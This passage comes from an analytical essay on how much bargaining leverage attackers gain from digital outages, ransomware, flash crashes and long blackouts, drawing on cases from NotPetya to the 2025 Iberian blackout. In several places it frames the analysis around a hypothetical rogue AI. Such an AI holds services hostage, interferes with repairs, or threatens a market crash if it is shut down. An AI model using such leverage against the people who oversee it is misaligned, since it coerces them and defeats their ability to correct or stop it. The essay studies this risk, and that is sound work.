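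Two rival analytics firms estimated the cost of the CrowdStrike outage, one at $5.4 billion and the other with a best estimate of $1.7 billion. Johansmeyer used the lower figure, partly because insurers' claims looked small, which is a fair reason. Another reason, given in *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, was that the higher figure would make the outage bigger than WannaCry. That reasoning is circular, because the size of the outage was in dispute.

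Some of the errors make cyber losses look too small. The figure for the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, an American medical payments company, comes from an early forecast of the parent company's costs, so it leaves out losses at the clinics and pharmacies that went unpaid. The catalogue also excludes attacks on a single company, such as the one that stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks in 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that assesses such events, estimated that this attack cost the British economy £1.9 billion, spread over more than 5,000 organisations. Many were suppliers, a group that NotPetya had not measurably harmed. Suppliers that sell mainly to one carmaker have nowhere else to send their parts when it stops production.

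Even large corrections of this kind would not bring cyber losses near those from natural disasters. Estimates that high come from models. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies (2014) described a hypothetical software failure whose worst versions did almost as much damage as the financial crisis of 2007 to 2012. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, published a scenario in 2023 in which an attack on the financial system cost the world $3.5 trillion over five years. Johansmeyer objects that this is more than ten times the cost of all the cyber catastrophes of the previous 25 years. That is a good reason to think such an event unlikely, but only a weak reason to think it impossible, especially from a new kind of attacker. The American Academy of Actuaries adds that most extreme scenarios are hard to compare because they differ in what they count.

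The argument that digital outages are reversible is weaker when it comes to how repair happens. The CrowdStrike failure left far more things to repair than Hurricane Ida did, and many had to be fixed in person. Recovery was still quick because restarting a computer takes minutes and needs no new transformer, but it depended on having enough technicians. Repair also doesn't undo losses during the outage, such as the doses Merck was unable to make or any deaths, which are as permanent as those in a flood.

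Maersk's recovery also depended on luck. Greenberg reports that NotPetya wiped nearly all of the company's copies of the directory that controlled access to its network, and that it had no usable backup. One copy survived at an office in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack, and staff carried it to Britain by plane. Without it, the rebuild would presumably have taken much longer than ten days. Damage to software is reversible only if somebody has kept a clean copy. In *Bad decisions have consequences* (2025), Johansmeyer warns that recovery also relies partly on insurers' capital, which a run of natural disasters could use up.

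The most serious gap in the evidence, for a hostage scenario, is that nobody interfered with the repairs. Maersk rebuilt after NotPetya without further attack, and CrowdStrike and the cloud companies were fixing their own mistakes. A rogue AI that wanted concessions would have a reason to keep the service down, and might still have access to the systems people were using to restore it. Maersk's two weeks is therefore only a lower bound on how long it would take to rebuild a large company's computers with an intruder still inside.

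## What did the attackers of Colonial Pipeline and other ransom takers get?

NotPetya's victims had nobody to bargain with. Criminals who use ransomware for money do bargain, and whether their victims pay puts rough limits on how much leverage they had. If a victim pays and has judged its own interests correctly, the leverage was worth at least the ransom. A refusal probably means the leverage was worth less than the demand, though the victim may just have been holding out for a lower price.

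### Six days at Colonial Pipeline

Colonial Pipeline carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from refineries on the Gulf Coast as far as New York Harbor. It normally moves about 100 million gallons a day, roughly 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Joseph Blount (2021), then the company's chief executive, gave the Senate a timeline of the attack in *Testimony of Joseph Blount*. Just before 5 am on Friday 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on an office computer. It came from DarkSide, a criminal gang thought to be based in Russia. A supervisor ordered a halt, staff began the shutdown at about 5:55, and by 6:10 all 5,500 miles of pipeline had stopped.

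DarkSide had locked Colonial's office systems. Investigators found no evidence that it had reached the computers that run the pipeline, but on the first morning nobody at Colonial could rule that out. Blount later said that even a 1% chance would have justified shutting down the pipeline. The precautionary shutdown caused a national fuel problem, which greatly increased the pressure to pay.

Colonial decided that evening to negotiate through hired experts. On Saturday 8 May it paid 75 bitcoins, then worth $4.4 million. According to the hearing transcript, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2022), Blount knew that the FBI discourages ransom payments but understood the decision to be the company's alone, and he kept the payment as quiet as he could.

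Meanwhile, staff ran a few local lines by hand. They considered running the whole system that way but concluded repairing the computers would be quicker. Many of the people who had once operated the pipeline manually had retired. Other workers read pressure gauges in the field and kept the line under pressure so it could restart sooner.

On Sunday 9 May the federal government declared an emergency covering 17 states, which let fuel truck drivers work longer hours. Over the next few days other waivers allowed heavier loads, relaxed fuel standards in some areas and let foreign ships carry fuel between American ports. By then motorists were panic buying. Blount described people filling garbage bags with petrol and fist-fighting in queues. Colonial began restarting the pipeline on the evening of Wednesday 12 May, and by Thursday the whole system was running again.

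### What ended the shortage

Nearly 16,000 petrol stations ran out of fuel, and shortages were worst after the pipeline restarted. On 14 May, the price-tracking company GasBuddy counted 87% of stations in Washington, D.C. as empty. When a leak closed part of the same pipeline in 2016, the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, noted that petrol moves through it at about five miles an hour, so some places could stay short for days after service resumed. Panic buying also emptied stations faster than deliveries could refill them.

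DTN's *Truckers Shift to Overdrive During Colonial Pipeline Outage* (2021) reports that supply across the region was returning to normal by 19 May. Cities that had ports or large storage tanks, or were near the pipeline, were restocking their neighbours. The shortage ended because the pipeline restarted, though trucks and waivers had eased it.

The shutdown had little effect on gas prices. University of Kansas' *Cyberattack on Colonial Pipeline affected gas prices far less than initially reported* (2021) describes a study in which Tsvetanov and Slaria compared daily prices in affected cities with those elsewhere. They attribute an average rise of only 4 cents a gallon to the shutdown, and found almost no effect until the very end of it. The national average reached its highest level in seven years that month, but it was already rising. Prices in Georgia rose by more than 30 cents during a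 10-day closure in 2016 that involved no attacker, according to Hart Energy. That figure is not adjusted for other causes, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the cyberattack clearly was not the pipeline's most expensive failure for drivers.

The ransom's contribution is harder to judge. DarkSide supplied a tool to unlock the files, but it was so slow, Bloomberg reported at the time, that Colonial kept restoring systems from its own backups. Blount told the senators that the tool had helped but was "not perfect". The backups were good, though staff needed days to work through them. A month after the attack, the company was only just bringing back seven of its finance systems. The payment saved a few days at most, and possibly none.

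Paying could still have been a sensible choice on the first evening. D in the earlier concession condition was $4.4 million, less than two and a half days' worth of the $670 million in dividends that Colonial paid its owners in 2018. If Blount thought the decryption tool had an even chance of working, it was worth buying as long as a working tool would save the company more than about $9 million. The public would have gained much more from an earlier restart. This leaves out F, the harm from showing that extortion works, but most of that harm fell on other companies.

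### How the gang reacted

DarkSide did not try to get more out of the crisis. On 10 May, with the pipeline still closed, it announced that its aim was to make money, not to cause problems for society, and promised to vet its partners' future targets. Within days it said it was shutting down. According to Kramer Levin's *DOJ Seizes Millions in Ransom Paid to Colonial Pipeline Hackers*, the gang cited its financial success and growing pressure from American law enforcement.

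On 7 June the Department of Justice announced that it had seized 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins, or 85% of them. The price of bitcoin had fallen, so they were worth only $2.3 million. The attack had closed the largest fuel pipeline in the United States, but the gang and its partners kept only 11.3 bitcoins, worth about $660,000 on the day Colonial paid.

The gang did not fully retire. A gang called BlackMatter appeared that summer with similar software, and the FBI later linked many of the people behind a third gang, BlackCat, to the first two. But the episode suggests that, beyond some point, causing more harm does not bring a criminal more money. A company may pay to end an outage, but if the outage frightens a whole country, the government gets involved, and it has more ways to retaliate than a company does.

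### Three more cases

On 14 May 2021, two days after Colonial Pipeline restarted, a gang called Conti locked computers at Ireland's Health Service Executive, which runs the country's public health system. The service switched off the rest of its network as a precaution. Conti reportedly demanded $20 million, and the Irish government refused to pay. On 20 May the gang handed over an unlocking tool for free, while still threatening to publish patients' data. Nobody outside the gang knows for certain why it gave the tool away, though attacking hospitals during a pandemic had drawn a lot of attention.

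This gave Ireland what the ransom was supposed to buy, without paying. Even so, the service took until 21 September to restore 99% of its applications, according to an independent review by the accounting firm PwC. The reviewers thought recovery would very probably have taken considerably longer without the tool. S, the loss that compliance would avoid, was therefore real but much smaller than the total damage.

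In April 2022 Conti attacked the government of Costa Rica, starting with the finance ministry. It demanded $10 million and later $20 million. President Carlos Alvarado refused to pay, and his successor, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency on taking office in May. Conti published most of the data it had stolen, urged Costa Ricans to rally for payment, and talked of overthrowing the government. The main tax and customs systems were down for about two months, so importers went back to paper forms. On 31 May another gang, Hive, attacked the agency that runs the country's public hospitals and demanded $5 million, which it did not get either.

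The size of the demand doesn't easily explain Costa Rica's refusal to pay. Wired reported business estimates of losses from $38 million a day to $125 million over two days. Even on the lower estimate, reopening customs one day sooner would have been worth more than the $20 million ransom. The government probably had little faith in Conti's promises, placed a high value on not rewarding extortion, and gave less weight to losses that fell on importers. It probably also wanted to avoid the humiliation of paying a gang that had threatened to overthrow it.

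In February 2024, BlackCat attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the American health system. Change's parent company, UnitedHealth, paid $22 million in bitcoin. Its chief executive, Andrew Witty, later told Congress that he had decided to pay to protect patients' information. BlackCat's operators disappeared with the money, and the partner who had carried out the attack complained of getting no share and claimed to still have the data. In April a different gang, RansomHub, demanded payment for what appeared to be the same files.

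| Case | Demand | Answer | Time to restore | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish health service, 2021 | $20 million | Refused, then got the tool free | 4 months (99% of applications) | About €80 million by October 2022 |
| Costa Rica, 2022 | $10 million, then $20 million | Refused | About 2 months (tax and customs) | $38 million to $63 million a day in trade, by business estimates |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $22 million (sum paid) | Paid, then faced a second demand | 2 weeks (pharmacy claims) to 9 months (main claims service) | $3.1 billion to UnitedHealth in 2024 |

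The $22 million ransom was 0.7% of what the attack cost UnitedHealth that year, so paying it might have seemed worthwhile even for a slim chance of protecting the data. But q, the chance that the attacker would keep its word, turned out to be close to zero. UnitedHealth had negotiated with one party, whose promises could not bind another party that held a copy of the files. The payment also didn't bring the service back quickly, because the company rebuilt much of Change's technology from scratch.

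The three durations show that months of repair can remain after a victim pays or gets a working tool. The networks were too different for the durations to show whether paying speeds up recovery.

### How many victims pay now

Coveware, which negotiates ransoms for victims, has the longest-running public figures on ransom payments. Its parent company, Veeam, says the share of cases ending in payment fell from 77% to 20% over six years. The share was 23% in the third quarter of 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025*. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that it reached a record low in the second quarter of 2026 and rose slightly in the third, when a little over a fifth of victims paid.

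Ransomware gangs' total income was roughly flat in 2025, while the number of attacks they claimed rose by half. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, found about $820 million in ransoms for 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Its 2024 total was $813 million when first published and has since risen to $892 million, and it expects the 2025 total to reach about $900 million as it identifies more payments.

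Ransomware gangs listed 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026, the most in any quarter so far, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*. Some large organisations rejected major demands that quarter, according to Davison (2026) in *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3*.

Estimates of how many victims pay depend heavily on who is counted:

| Data | Who is counted | Share paying | Typical payment |
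|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware, third quarter of 2026 | Its own cases, including data theft alone | Just over 20% | $400,000 (median) |
| GuidePoint, third quarter of 2026 | 29 clients in negotiations | Just under 21% | $321,000 (average) |
| Chainalysis, 2025 | Traced payments and claimed attacks | 28% | Nearly $60,000 (median) |
| Sophos, 2026 | Surveyed organisations whose data attackers encrypted | 48% | |

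The security company Sophos found no decline. In its *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 48% of victims with encrypted data had paid, close to the average of the previous four years. The two companies' figures differ partly because Coveware also counts cases where criminals only stole data, and victims are less likely to pay in those cases. Some of the long decline in Coveware's figures may therefore reflect a change in the crimes, as well as more victims refusing to pay. Sophos' figures come from a survey, so they depend on what respondents choose to disclose.

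Figures from the smaller samples can swing a lot. Hinton (2026) notes in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* that GuidePoint's figure amounts to about six paying clients and that its cases lean towards severe attacks. Coveware's average payment fell by 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, largely because a few very big payments had inflated the earlier average, while its median rose by 167%. Chainalysis doesn't rely on a small sample, but it can count only the payments it recognises. It also warns that gangs sometimes repost old victims or invent new ones, which would make the share that pays look too low.

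Even with these uncertainties, ransoms are small compared with the damage. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost Britain about three times as much as all the ransom payments Chainalysis traced to ransomware gangs that year.

### Why secrecy is hard to sell

Some victims seem to refuse to pay because they lack assurance that the gang will do what it promises. A gang can show that its unlocking tool works by opening a few files, but it cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of stolen data. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that only 15% of victims of data theft alone paid in the second quarter of 2026, a record low. Such victims also have no outage to end, so S is often smaller too, and these figures are not enough to separate the two explanations.

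Victims have good reason to doubt that paying a gang will get stolen data deleted or keep an attack secret. In 2024 police disrupted LockBit, once the most active gang, and found that it had kept data that victims had paid it to delete. Veeam says that investigators found no deliberate deletions since 2022, a period in which the gang attacked about 7,000 victims. In June 2026 criminals stole customer records from the software company Klue. Someone reportedly paid to have the records deleted, but a separate group turned out to have samples of the data and the victims' names. Later that year a leak of the Silent Ransom Group's internal chats identified several victims that had paid to keep their incidents secret.

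This has made a once profitable method much less profitable. Coveware estimates that close to a quarter of victims paid in the Cl0p gang's first mass data-theft campaign, in 2021. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes declining returns from the gang's later campaigns.

Many gangs no longer last long enough to earn a reputation for keeping their word, so their victims have little basis for judging their promises. Pogorelec counts 117 active brands in the third quarter of 2026, of which 42 had never claimed a victim before. One of them, Orova, appeared in July and listed 35 victims in August but only two in September.

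### Laws against paying

Most countries still let private companies pay ransoms. American companies risk breaking the law if the recipient is under sanctions, so Colonial's advisers repeatedly checked whether DarkSide was. North Carolina and Florida have banned their public bodies from paying. In 2023 about 40 governments also pledged not to use central government money for ransoms, but the pledge does not bind companies or most local authorities.

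Britain plans a broader ban. On 3 December 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world* (2026) announced that schools, councils and hospitals would no longer be allowed to pay ransoms. Martin (2026) reports in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* that the ban will also cover operators of critical infrastructure. It could therefore apply to a British company in Colonial's position. The ban is not yet law, but the government intends to include it in a forthcoming National Security Bill.

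Other parts of the plan are weaker than officials had hoped. They had wanted every victim to report attacks and get a licence before paying. Under the new version, only medium and large organisations must report an attack, and they have 72 hours to do so. Those still allowed to pay need only disclose the payment afterwards, so the government would have no formal chance to stop a payment by a retailer, for example.

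The case for banning ransom payments follows from F. A hospital that pays gets its computers back, if the gang cooperates, but other hospitals suffer most of the harm from encouraging the next attack. A ban makes the hospital act as if it would suffer that harm itself. It can also deter threats, as Schelling described, because a target that cannot give in is less attractive to threaten.

The ban may not deter gangs if they doubt that the government would enforce it with patients at risk. If ministers made an exception under pressure, gangs would learn to cause that kind of emergency. A ban might also lead victims to pay secretly. Gangs have continued to attack public bodies in both American states with bans, but it is unclear whether the bans have reduced attacks, because nobody knows how many there would have been otherwise.

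### Has anyone won more than money?

Companies do pay ransoms, but the sums are modest by the standards of a hostage crisis. In the largest ransom payment publicly known by the end of 2024, an unnamed company paid $75 million to a gang called Dark Angels. These payments show only the minimum leverage a gang had, because a gang that doesn't know how much a victim would pay may ask for too little. Colonial paid $4.4 million, but might well have paid more.

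Governments refuse to pay less consistently than the Irish and Costa Rican cases suggest. In the Sophos survey, 72% of state and local government bodies paid, more than in any other sector. Two small Florida cities, Riviera Beach and Lake City, paid about $600,000 and $460,000 in 2019, before the state's ban. A city council bears all the harm from its own outage but little of the harm from attacks that its payment encourages elsewhere. F is much larger for a national government, which has to consider every ministry, hospital and school that might be attacked next. Even national governments may not always refuse. Politico reported in 2024 that Iran had pressed a technology company to pay at least $3 million to stop hackers from releasing data from many of the country's banks.

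Demands for anything other than money are rare and have mostly failed. In January 2022 the Cyber Partisans, a group opposed to the Belarusian government, said they had encrypted much of the state railway's data. They offered the keys in exchange for the release of 50 political prisoners and the removal of Russian troops. The government did not agree, and a month later Russian forces invaded Ukraine partly from Belarusian territory. In September 2026 hackers using the name ShinyHunters defaced Cl0p's website, demanded money and a public apology, and said the terms would get worse every 24 hours. Cl0p removed the mention of an apology and told visitors that the attackers' contact details did not work.

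Lapsus$, a group that attacked the chipmaker Nvidia in 2022, may have come closest to success. It threatened to publish stolen files unless Nvidia removed a limit on how fast its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency and released the source code of its drivers, the software that operates the cards. Nvidia published the code for part of its Linux drivers that May and removed the mining limit in October. But the limit had lost most of its purpose in September, when the cryptocurrency Ethereum stopped using graphics cards for mining. Nvidia never announced a deal or said that the threat had influenced either decision.

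## What do flash crashes show about harm at machine speed?

Colonial Pipeline's managers had most of a day to decide whether to negotiate, but financial markets can lose far more money before anyone has time to meet. In a flash crash, prices plunge and then recover within minutes, usually without news that explains the fall. Computer programs place most of the orders in large markets. When prices move unusually fast, some programs sell because others are selling, and some stop trading. Sellers then have to accept lower and lower prices until buyers return.

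### Wall Street on 6 May 2010

The best-documented flash crash hit American markets on 6 May 2010. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report that autumn, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints a summary. Traders were already nervous because Greece seemed close to defaulting on its debts. At 2:32 pm an investment firm began selling $4.1 billion of E-minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The firm had set its selling program to match 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

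High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. At 2:41 they began selling heavily, often to one another. Their trading raised the volume, so the firm's program sold faster, even though few buyers who would hold the contracts had appeared. Other traders bought the falling E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. The E-mini lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and by then buy orders for it had shrunk to less than 1% of that morning's level.

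At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during such a halt, and that the exchange then sets a new price by auction. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

Many individual shares kept falling. Firms that normally stand ready to buy had programs that paused when prices moved too far, leaving staff to decide whether to resume. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation, says these firms could not tell whether prices were really moving that fast or their data was wrong. Shares in the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble were down 23% at one point and 36% a minute later, then rose by more than a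 quarter in five minutes. Some other shares traded at a penny and some at $100,000, because the only orders left were placeholders that nobody had expected to be filled.

By about 3 pm most prices were back to normal. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The main indices closed about 3% down, though they had lost much of that before the crash began.

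The cancellations did not help everyone. More than 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their earlier price, but FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* points out that investors who sold cheaply could still have lost a lot. Procter & Gamble's lowest price was well inside the 60% limit, so sales at that price stood. The buyer gained what the seller lost, so much of the direct harm was a transfer between traders.

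### A disputed cause

The regulators blamed a very large sale in an already nervous market. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange contested this, according to Fortune (2016). Varma complains in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* that the regulators relied on interviews to explain why individual shares fell furthest several minutes after the index had begun to recover. Berman defends the interviews on the grounds that the people questioned were the ones who had stopped buying.

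Kirilenko and colleagues compared E-mini trading on 6 May with the three days before. The high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. They and slower firms in the same business never held more than a combined net 6,000 contracts, while the investment firm was selling 75,000. This supports the view that the sale was too big for them to absorb. It also fits Berman's conclusion that the fast traders did not start the wave of selling but joined it as prices fell.

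In 2015 American prosecutors accused Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from a house near Heathrow Airport, of misleading other traders with orders he meant to cancel. Sarao admitted contributing to the imbalance of orders on the day of the crash. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) records penalties of more than $38 million. But a study co-written by Joseph Grundfest, a former SEC commissioner, had found it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders caused the crash, as Fortune (2016) reported. Both could be right, since Sarao may have contributed to a crash that would have happened anyway. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

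The dispute also affects how believable a threat to cause a crash would be. Within the previous year, the same investment firm had sold at least as many E-minis in one day without a flash crash, but it had sold them more slowly and with attention to price. The effect of such a large sale evidently depended on how the firm sold and how nervous other traders were. Someone who claimed to have caused the 2010 crash would therefore have struggled to prove it, and would have found it even harder to guarantee another.

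### Later crashes and trading errors

On 1 August 2012, a faulty software installation at Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, sent more than 4 million orders into the market in 45 minutes. The SEC found that Knight had been trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks. The Los Angeles Times article *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy and that investors had to rescue it.

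The fall in European shares on 2 May 2022 began with a typing error. A Citigroup trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it, according to the FCA, a British financial regulator, and the rest went to a program designed to sell in portions over the day. The trader cancelled the order after the program had sold $1.4 billion, less than 1% of what it had received. Even so, Sweden's main share index dropped 7.9% within minutes. Caproasia (2024) cites an estimate that the error might cost Citigroup more than $50 million. British regulators later fined the bank nearly £62 million in total.

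President Trump's announcement of a 100% tariff on Chinese imports triggered the cryptocurrency crash of 10 October 2025. Many traders had borrowed money to make bigger bets. When such a bet loses too much, the exchange automatically closes it by selling what the trader holds, which lowers prices further and forces other bets to close. CoinGecko counted more than $19 billion of forced closures over two days, including $3.21 billion in a single minute. The traders' own losses were smaller because that total includes borrowed money.

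A token meant to be worth a dollar fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, but stayed close to a dollar on most others, according to Galaxy's *Crypto’s Most Violent Flash Crash Yet*. Binance admitted to technical problems and compensated some users, as Bloomberg's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025) reports.

| Event | Duration | Size | Who lost | What was reversed |
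|---|---|---|---|---|
| US markets, May 2010 | 4.5 minutes (index), about 20 (single shares) | E-mini down more than 5% | Investors who sold at low prices | Most of the fall, and over 20,000 trades |
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | 45 minutes | Over $460 million lost | Knight | Trades in six stocks |
| Citigroup error, May 2022 | Minutes | $1.4 billion sold by mistake | Citigroup, and investors who sold at low prices | Most of the fall |
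| Cryptocurrencies, October 2025 | Worst selling within 40 minutes | Over $19 billion of bets closed | Traders who had borrowed | $283 million paid to users and $300 million more promised |

No flash crash in 2026 appears to have been larger. *Retail capitulates with biggest day of selling in 2026* (Kawa, 2026) describes a drop of well over 5% in American shares in November 2026, but it happened over five trading sessions and was centred on AI and technology companies. Small investors on Robinhood bought heavily on the Thursday, then on the Friday sold more individual shares than on any other day that year.

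### How exchanges stop and undo a crash

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices move too far or too fast. It is crude because it stops everyone from trading, but it gives people time to check their data and decide whether they want to buy. The American market had circuit breakers in May 2010, but the fall was not large enough to trigger them. Individual firms had their own pauses, and Berman thinks these made the fall worse because they came at different times.

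On 10 June 2010, five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved a five-minute halt for any share in the S&P 500 that moved 10% within five minutes. Exchanges later replaced this with a rule that blocks trades outside a moving band of prices. A pause can end a panic about false prices, but it cannot make people buy when they have good reasons to sell. The halt for the whole market, which still exists, now lasts 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%. It was triggered four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and on most of those days shares fell further afterwards.

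Exchanges can also cancel trades, because they know who made each one and both sides have accepted their rules. They have some time to do this, since the money and shares changed hands three business days after a trade in 2010 and now do so after one. On 6 May, officials from the exchanges agreed on the 60% limit only as the markets closed, according to the SEC. The uncertainty did some harm, because some traders had held back from buying partly for fear that an exchange would cancel one of two matching trades and leave them stuck with the other. The SEC approved clearer rules for cancellations that September.

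### Why there is no time to give in

A company locked out of its computers can pay on the second day to avoid losses on the tenth, but a flash crash would probably be over before anyone could answer a demand. S, the loss that compliance would avoid, would then be zero, however much money people had already lost. Even at Knight, where the fault lasted 45 minutes, somebody would have had to read the demand, find a person with the authority to accept it and arrange a payment while staff were trying to stop the orders.

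That leaves the threat of another crash. Suppose a firm would lose $500 million in a repeat but sees only a one in five chance that the attacker can and will cause one, so S is $100 million. If q, the chance that the attacker keeps its word, is 0.5, the firm would pay at most $50 million, less the harm from showing that extortion works.

An attacker could threaten a series of crashes, which would raise S, but each one would help the exchanges improve their defences. It would also be unclear who should pay, because the losses fall on scattered investors while people who bought at the bottom profit. An exchange or a government could bargain on everyone's behalf, but it could also close the market for a while. American stock exchanges stayed shut for four trading days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. An attacker able to keep them shut for weeks would have a stronger position, but it would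 then be threatening a long outage instead of a fast crash.

Speed is more useful for deterrence. Suppose an attacker that has not yet done any harm threatens to cause a crash if it is shut down. The target can comply for as long as it likes, and it knows that it could not step in once a crash began. But the target must also believe that the attacker can cause a crash at will, and the arguments over the 2010 flash crash suggest that this would be difficult to show.

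### The Binance theft

Some digital transfers are as fast as a flash crash but much harder to undo. On or about 29 October 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the thieves spent days swapping the money between currencies in thousands of apparently automated transactions. No exchange could cancel those transfers the way stock exchanges cancelled trades after the 2010 flash crash. The FBI published a list of the thieves' addresses and asked other companies not to do business with them, which can make stolen money harder to spend but does not return it.

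According to The New Indian Express' *FBI accuses North Korea of stealing over $6 billion* (2026), Binance said it was replacing the missing tokens with its own funds, so its customers did not bear the loss, at least at first.

The sum was about seven times all the ransom payments that Chainalysis traced for 2025, but the theft shows little about leverage. There is no sign that the thieves demanded anything from Binance or from a government, and North Korea won no political concession. Radcliffe explains in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that American officials see such thefts as a way to raise money for the regime. In Schelling's terms, this was brute force. A thief could try to bargain by offering to return the money, but it would have to give up what it had stolen.

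### If confidence does not recover

A crash could do lasting harm if people stopped trusting the market. Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* calls the effect on ordinary investors' confidence "long-lasting and devastating". Investors took money out of American share funds for months afterwards. But they had recently lived through the 2008 financial crisis, and Europe's debt crisis was continuing, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to the 20-minute crash.

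An attacker would gain little leverage from the confidence lost in a single crash, because it could not restore that confidence in return for a payment. News that an exchange had paid might even frighten more investors away. The attacker would have more leverage if investors stayed away because they expected another attack. The harm would then last, as it does in an outage, and a promise to stop could be worth paying for if investors believed it.

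## How long before lost power, telephones or hospital systems cost lives?

Nobody can undo a death the way an exchange can cancel trades after a flash crash, so a threat to life is useful to an attacker only if the target has time to give in before people die. That time depends on which services rely on one another, and on reserves such as fuel, stored water, batteries and medicines.

### How buffers set the pace

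A hospital that loses mains power switches to a generator, which runs until its fuel is gone. Someone then has to order more diesel, pump it into a truck and drive it to the hospital. A long blackout can stop the telephones and fuel pumps too, so the hospital may be unable to refill its tank even if there is plenty of diesel nearby. The hospital also needs water, drugs and staff.

As a rough rule, a service fails when it runs out of the first thing it cannot do without:

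T = min(tᵢ + bᵢ)

Here tᵢ is when deliveries of input i stop, and bᵢ is how long the remaining stock lasts. Suppose a blackout stops fuel deliveries at once and the water supply after 6 hours. A hospital with 72 hours of fuel and 24 hours of stored water would be in serious trouble at hour 30, and a bigger fuel tank would not delay this. In practice staff ration supplies, so services usually decline gradually instead of stopping at a set hour.

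### A timeline for a long blackout

The German parliament's technology assessment office studied these dependencies in a hypothetical blackout of at least two weeks across several German states. In *Hazards and vulnerability in modern societies*, Petermann, Bradke and colleagues (2010) expected most of the damage to come within a week.

| Time since the power failed | Expected effects |
|---|---|
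| Minutes | Electric trains stop, junctions jam, landlines fail and callers overload the mobile networks. Cash machines and most filling stations stop working. |
| Hours | Taps run dry where water depends on pumps. Many mobile masts use up their backup power. |
| 1 day | Most doctors' offices and pharmacies have closed. Some dialysis centres and nursing homes have to move people out. |
| 2 to 3 days | Food warehouses lose their refrigeration, and shops begin to run out of food. |
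| 1 week | Insulin, blood and dialysis fluid are short. Medical care breaks down without outside help, and many people may die. |

Petermann and colleagues expected some services to keep working. Large airports could run a limited number of flights throughout the outage, and banks could still settle payments with one another, though their customers would have no way to pay in shops. Germany also had large fuel reserves, and gravity could fill tank trucks without electric pumps. But officials would struggle to get the fuel to the right places because they could hardly communicate.

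The study concluded that even a full mobilisation of help could only lessen such a catastrophe. At the time, its authors knew of no blackout that had lasted more than a few days, so this conclusion was a forecast based on known dependencies and stocks.

### Ten hours in Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, power failed across mainland Spain and Portugal. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes a combination of causes, including weak voltage control. Rising voltage made generators in Spain disconnect, which pushed the voltage higher and disconnected more of them. The peninsula separated from the French and Moroccan grids 24 seconds after the first major loss of generation, according to the timeline in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

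The blackout affected more than 50 million people (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*). Operators finished restoring the transmission grid at 00:22 in Portugal and at 4:00 in Spain (Balkan Green Energy News). Most people had power again after about ten hours, though some areas waited up to 16 (heise online, *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*). Spain's main employers' association estimated the economic loss at €1.6 billion, or about 0.1% of the country's annual output.

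Officials confirmed eight deaths from the 2025 Iberian blackout, half of them from fires or from generator and heater fumes. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates how many less obvious deaths there were. It uses records from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died without the blackout, allowing for temperature, holidays and the COVID-19 pandemic. In Spain, 167 more people died than expected on the day of the blackout and the next two days, with a 95% range of 28 to 300. Most of the excess was among women aged 85 and over. The study found no clear excess in Portugal.

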